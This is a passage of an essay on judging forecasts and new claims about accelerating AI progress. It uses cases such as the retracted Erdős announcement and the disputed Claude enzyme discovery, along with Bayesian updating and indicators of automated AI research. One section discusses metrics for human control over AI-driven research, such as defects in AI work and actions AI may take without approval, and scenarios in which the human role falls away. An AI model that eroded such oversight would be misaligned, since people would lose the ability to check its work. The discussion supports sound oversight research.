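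Tadepalli is also doubtful because Google DeepMind's recent models have caught up on public benchmarks. That would be surprising if better internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a compounding lead.

### What a track record can show

Forecasters have quite a good record on shorter-term, more ordinary questions, but no one has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

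Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on standard questions, but according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), researchers still have to find out how quickly that success decays on other kinds of question. Expertise may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

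A good score on many AI questions is also less evidence than it seems, because the results tend to move together. If models improve faster than expected, a cautious forecaster will guess too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons all at once, and those misses are little more than one mistake. That mistake is a reason to expect higher benchmark scores next year, but it is much weaker evidence about whether research judgment will improve at the same rate or whether the feedback loop will sustain itself.

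Past results help decide between two theories only if the theories predicted them differently. A forecaster who expects an explosion in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 may predict the same benchmark scores for 2026, so those scores would favour neither. The speed-up at Anthropic is more useful because its probability differed between the models. For example, if it had a 4% chance under a fast model and a 1% chance under a slow one, a real speed-up would favour the fast model by four to one, even though it was unlikely under both.

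The next forecast to be tested, and soon, is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to mean AI that can do all or virtually all AI research without human help. In November, METR thought that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not do this. If no AI can do so by spring, Anthropic's forecast will have failed, but that will be only weak evidence against a forecast of 2028.

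## Judging new claims as they appear

Forecasts take months or years to test, but new claims about AI progress appear every week, and people have to decide how seriously to take them before anyone has checked. Observers making these early judgments have mistaken old results for breakthroughs, and they have also declared that progress was stalling just as a faster method arrived.

### The reported slowdown of late 2024

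In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the leading AI companies' newest models were improving less than expected. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was reportedly a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

The reports mainly concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But OpenAI had introduced o1, its first reasoning model, that September and published its scores. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. A careful reader in November could therefore have known that one way of improving models seemed to be yielding less and that another had just produced a very large gain, although nobody could have known how far the new method would go.

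Later models settled that. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, about six weeks after the first report. Reasoning models have since improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's capability index. The reporters may well have been right about pretraining, but it was a mistake to treat pretraining as the only source of progress.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

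In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had instead found published papers that already contained the answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. According to The Decoder, "open" on that site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

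Anyone could have found the error that day. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an earlier post had credited GPT-5 with resolving problem 339 by realising that it had been solved 20 years before. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". The website's history was another clue. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that for some of them the proof was years old.

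The retraction only removed a piece of evidence and gave little indication of whether AI would soon solve such problems. Some people then overcorrected. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a Bloomberg column published that week, called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

The next claims were mixed. On Christmas morning, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. By 4 January 2026, eleven weeks after Weil's post, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported new solutions to four Erdős problems and forgotten solutions to nine others. About 70% of the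 "open" problems that AI resolved in that batch already had an answer, so readers had good reason to expect the same of the next claim.

OpenAI handled its next big Erdős result very differently, and a cautious reader could have accepted the claim on the day it appeared. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. It released the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the model was unlikely to have copied the answer.

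### The disputed enzyme system of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. One system had a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool.

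Readers could learn a lot about the claim's limits that day. Constantin (2026) stated the main one in the headline, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but also said that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

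The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes more human involvement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the agents ran the first phase alone, but in the second phase the researchers directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

A few days later, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that a team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, so a literature search would not have found it. But the team had shared unpublished material with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, but he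 suspects that people guided the search more than the announcement implied.

By mid-October nothing had settled the dispute. Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly. This is decent evidence of how the agents found the system, though it doesn't rule out help from the training data. An outside audit could check whether that data included the Copenhagen team's work, and the team could release dated drafts, which could show who noticed the repeats first. Anthropic could also run the same search on DNA sequenced after Claude's training ended, which would be a cleaner test of its ability to find such systems.

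Who was first matters less for judging the pace of progress. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a viral post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Even if Anthropic is right on every disputed point, AI sped up the search, but the slower laboratory work remains.

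### Why a doubled time horizon is not "twice as good"

Some errors come from misdescribing a sound result. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report published by Coast FM in February, attributed to METR the claim that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured only the length of software tasks that a model succeeds at half the time.

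The difference becomes large after a few doublings. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles five times, from one hour to 32 hours. With the typical slope of METR's curves, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 95%. Calling the model "32 times as good" would make little sense to someone who only needs it for one-hour tasks, because it succeeds about twice as often as before.

The seven-month figure was also out of date. METR's January update had put the recent doubling time at a little over four months, so the sentence understated how often doublings came, as well as exaggerating what each one meant. The rest of the article was more careful. It explained the 50% success rate and quoted a METR researcher on how uncertain the latest measurement was.

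### Seven checks

The questions below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest to answer. A reader can often answer the first within minutes, but the last may take a year.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| What exactly did someone measure? | Confusing a narrow result with general ability |
| Could the answers have leaked into the model's training? | Mistaking recall for new ability |
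| How much computing power did it take? | Mistaking a bigger effort for a better model |
| How many attempts failed? | Judging from the successes alone |
| Who gains if people believe it? | Treating a selective account as a complete one |
| Did an independent measure move too? | Mistaking a quirk of one test for a general change |
| Do later models keep up the pace? | Mistaking a one-off jump for an acceleration |

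The first question would have caught both the Erdős error and "twice as good".

Leaks are harder to rule out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that test makers take some problems from public code, competitions and papers, all of which may be in the training data. Using unsolved problems helps, but almost everyone had forgotten that problem 333 already had an answer. The Copenhagen case shows that a model may have access even to unpublished work.

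It is best to judge an agent's failures and its use of computing power together. In May 2026 a DeepMind team reported that its best AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem attempted, each solution cost about $12,000. Because the team published the number of attempts, others can compare a later model fairly. An agent that solved 18 of the same problems would be clear progress if it spent the same amount, but might not be if it spent ten times as much.

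A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for outside confirmation, but it doesn't make a claim false. OpenAI stood to gain from both the October announcement and the unit distance result, and only the first was wrong. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may also understate AI's role in important decisions, because they want to protect their own reputations.

An independent measure should use different tasks and, ideally, be run by different people. Small changes in how a model runs a test can alter its score, so two results from the same laboratory may share a flaw. The last check is slow because even a doubling in the pace of progress can take months to distinguish from noise.

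### How far to change one's mind

Few claims pass or fail every check, so readers need a way to respond to partial evidence. Bayes' rule gives one:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the acceleration is real than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI progress has accelerated, or odds of 1 to 9. A result that is three times as likely if the acceleration is real raises those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

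| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One item, three times likelier if acceleration is real | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The same item, plus a news story repeating it | about 3 to 9 | about 25% |
| Two independent items of that strength | 9 to 9 | 50% |

A repeated report hardly changes the odds because news outlets would probably have run the story whether or not progress had accelerated. Repeats are easy to mistake for new evidence. In the enzyme dispute, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) was a republished New York Times story, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) retold it in Turkish. Someone who treated one result and three reports of it as four independent items would multiply the odds by 81 and end up 90% sure.

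Readers should reverse a change in their estimate if the evidence behind it turns out to be wrong. Someone who went from 10% to 25% because of Weil's post should have returned to about 10% after Bloom's correction. There was little reason to go much lower, since OpenAI's failure to solve ten problems that weekend would have been unsurprising either way.

A result that fails to appear is also evidence. Suppose a certain result has a 60% chance of appearing this year if progress has accelerated and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The chances of not seeing it are then 40% and 80%, so if the year ends without it, the odds of an acceleration halve and a 10% belief falls to about 5%. People who update only on striking announcements will drift towards believing in an acceleration even when none is happening.

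The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood ratio is usually a guess. Asking how often such an announcement would appear if the pace had not changed can improve the guess. Companies announce impressive new models whether or not the pace has changed, so a launch by itself has a ratio close to 1.

### Indicators chosen in advance

People can always find some measure that moved in the direction they expected. Naming the measures beforehand makes this harder. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop to choose indicators of automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) lists these indicators and marks which seemed especially valuable and which seemed easy to collect. The table compares five of them with data from later in 2026.

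| Indicator | How the workshop marked it | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | Valuable and feasible | METR's horizons doubled about every 3.6 months |
| The pace of AI research itself | Valuable and feasible | METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace |
| Researchers' impressions | Valuable and feasible | Anthropic's staff put their average speed-up at about 12 times |
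| Size and difficulty of the tasks people delegate to AI | Valuable | Success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% |
| Completing "messy" tasks | Valuable | METR's rating of AI-designed tests rose from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" |

All five favour an acceleration to some degree, but they are not independent. Two come from inside Anthropic, where much of the evidence is redacted, and METR produced three of the figures. The workshop also did not set values that would count as an acceleration. An observer can fix that by writing down a dated prediction, such as how far Anthropic's public models should rise above Epoch AI's trend line within a year if their pace has doubled.

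Toner and colleagues also ranked research skills from lowest to highest: software engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. How long models take to master the lower skills may give some indication of when they will master the highest. But there may be little data on the highest skills until shortly before full automation, and in January the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

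In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, covering experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and company organisation. The most direct measure of pace is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. But this measure can miss a ceiling on performance. For example, reaching 50% on a benchmark could take less computing power every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%.

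Several of the other metrics concern human control, including how often people find defects in AI-generated work, how much time researchers spend checking it, and which actions AI may take without approval. Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If AI plays a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is more worrying than either change alone.

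The number of human researchers at AI companies is a poor early warning sign. Until AI can do all of the research, people are needed for whatever remains, which makes their work more valuable. So even as AI does more, companies may keep hiring almost until it can do everything. Toner and colleagues add that if automation comes quickly, companies could sideline their researchers before employment figures change.

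### When both sides can explain the data

The CSET workshop brought together people who expect rapid progress to superintelligence and people who expect an earlier plateau. One of its main findings was that new data may not settle the argument, because each side can explain results that seem to favour the other.

For example, in 2025 AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up once they improved. People also disagree about what signs of progress mean. As models take over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will increasingly drive further automation, while those who expect slow progress suspect that the easiest tasks went first and that progress will stall.

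Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go, which can look much alike at first:

| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising as improvements compound | Falls towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks as automation spreads |
| Amdahl's law | Stays manageable, limited by tasks AI can't do | Remains close to the work |
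| Expanding pie | May be very fast | Remains central, because new kinds of work keep appearing |

AI does more of today's research tasks in all four scenarios, so a rising share of automated work isn't evidence for one over another. Two more useful signs are whether the overall pace also rises and whether researchers keep finding new tasks that only they can do. Neither sign distinguishes an explosion from a fizzle early on, because a fizzle can also begin with a rising pace.

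A theory that can explain either result is hard to refute, but when both sides give probabilities in advance, it also gains little support if it turns out to be right. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that agents will double their success rate on week-long research tasks within a year, and another, who thinks it could go either way, gives 50%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first person by 1.6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 2.5 to 1.

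If both people say 80%, they need a different question. Toner and colleagues suggest asking how easily skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Researchers could measure whether models learn unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples as AI does more of the research. Some workshop participants expected broad abilities to follow almost automatically, while others thought each new field would need costly data.

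### False alarms and late recognition

Someone who waits for conclusive evidence will avoid false alarms but may recognise a real acceleration too late. If progress is running at five times its old pace, AI advances as much during a three-month delay as it used to in 15 months. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen almost unseen inside companies and have few outward effects until the resulting systems start to operate elsewhere.

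False alarms also do harm. Chan and colleagues worry that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. If the progress isn't real, those restrictions needlessly delay useful technology. Repeated false alarms also make people more likely to ignore real ones. After Weil's retraction and Barreto's Christmas mistake, it would have been natural to dismiss the solution to problem 728 a few days later.

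The right point at which to act depends on how the two costs compare. If F is the cost of acting when there is no acceleration, and L is the extra cost of failing to act when there is one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of an acceleration is above:

F / (F + L)

A drastic measure has a higher F, so it needs stronger evidence. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Action | L compared with F | Act if the probability is above |
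|---|---|---|
| Ask companies for more data | 19 times as large | 5% |
| Prepare emergency plans | 9 times as large | 10% |
| Delay the release of a powerful model | 3 times as large | 25% |
| Halt the training of more powerful models | The same | 50% |

With these numbers, one good piece of evidence moves the reader in the earlier example from the threshold for emergency plans to the threshold for delaying a release, and a second moves them to the threshold for a halt. People who fully agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do because they assign different values to F and L.

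Some measures have little downside even if the alarm is false. Toner and colleagues recommend strengthening cyber defences, planning for labour-market upheaval and preparing emergency plans for a rapid rise in AI capabilities. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than late recognition, because it tends to become obvious as ordinary data come in, while the time lost to late recognition can't be recovered. But a restriction can outlast the evidence that justified it, so giving it an expiry date reduces the harm from a false alarm. If an expiry date halved F in the last row of the table, the threshold for a halt would fall from 50% to 33%.
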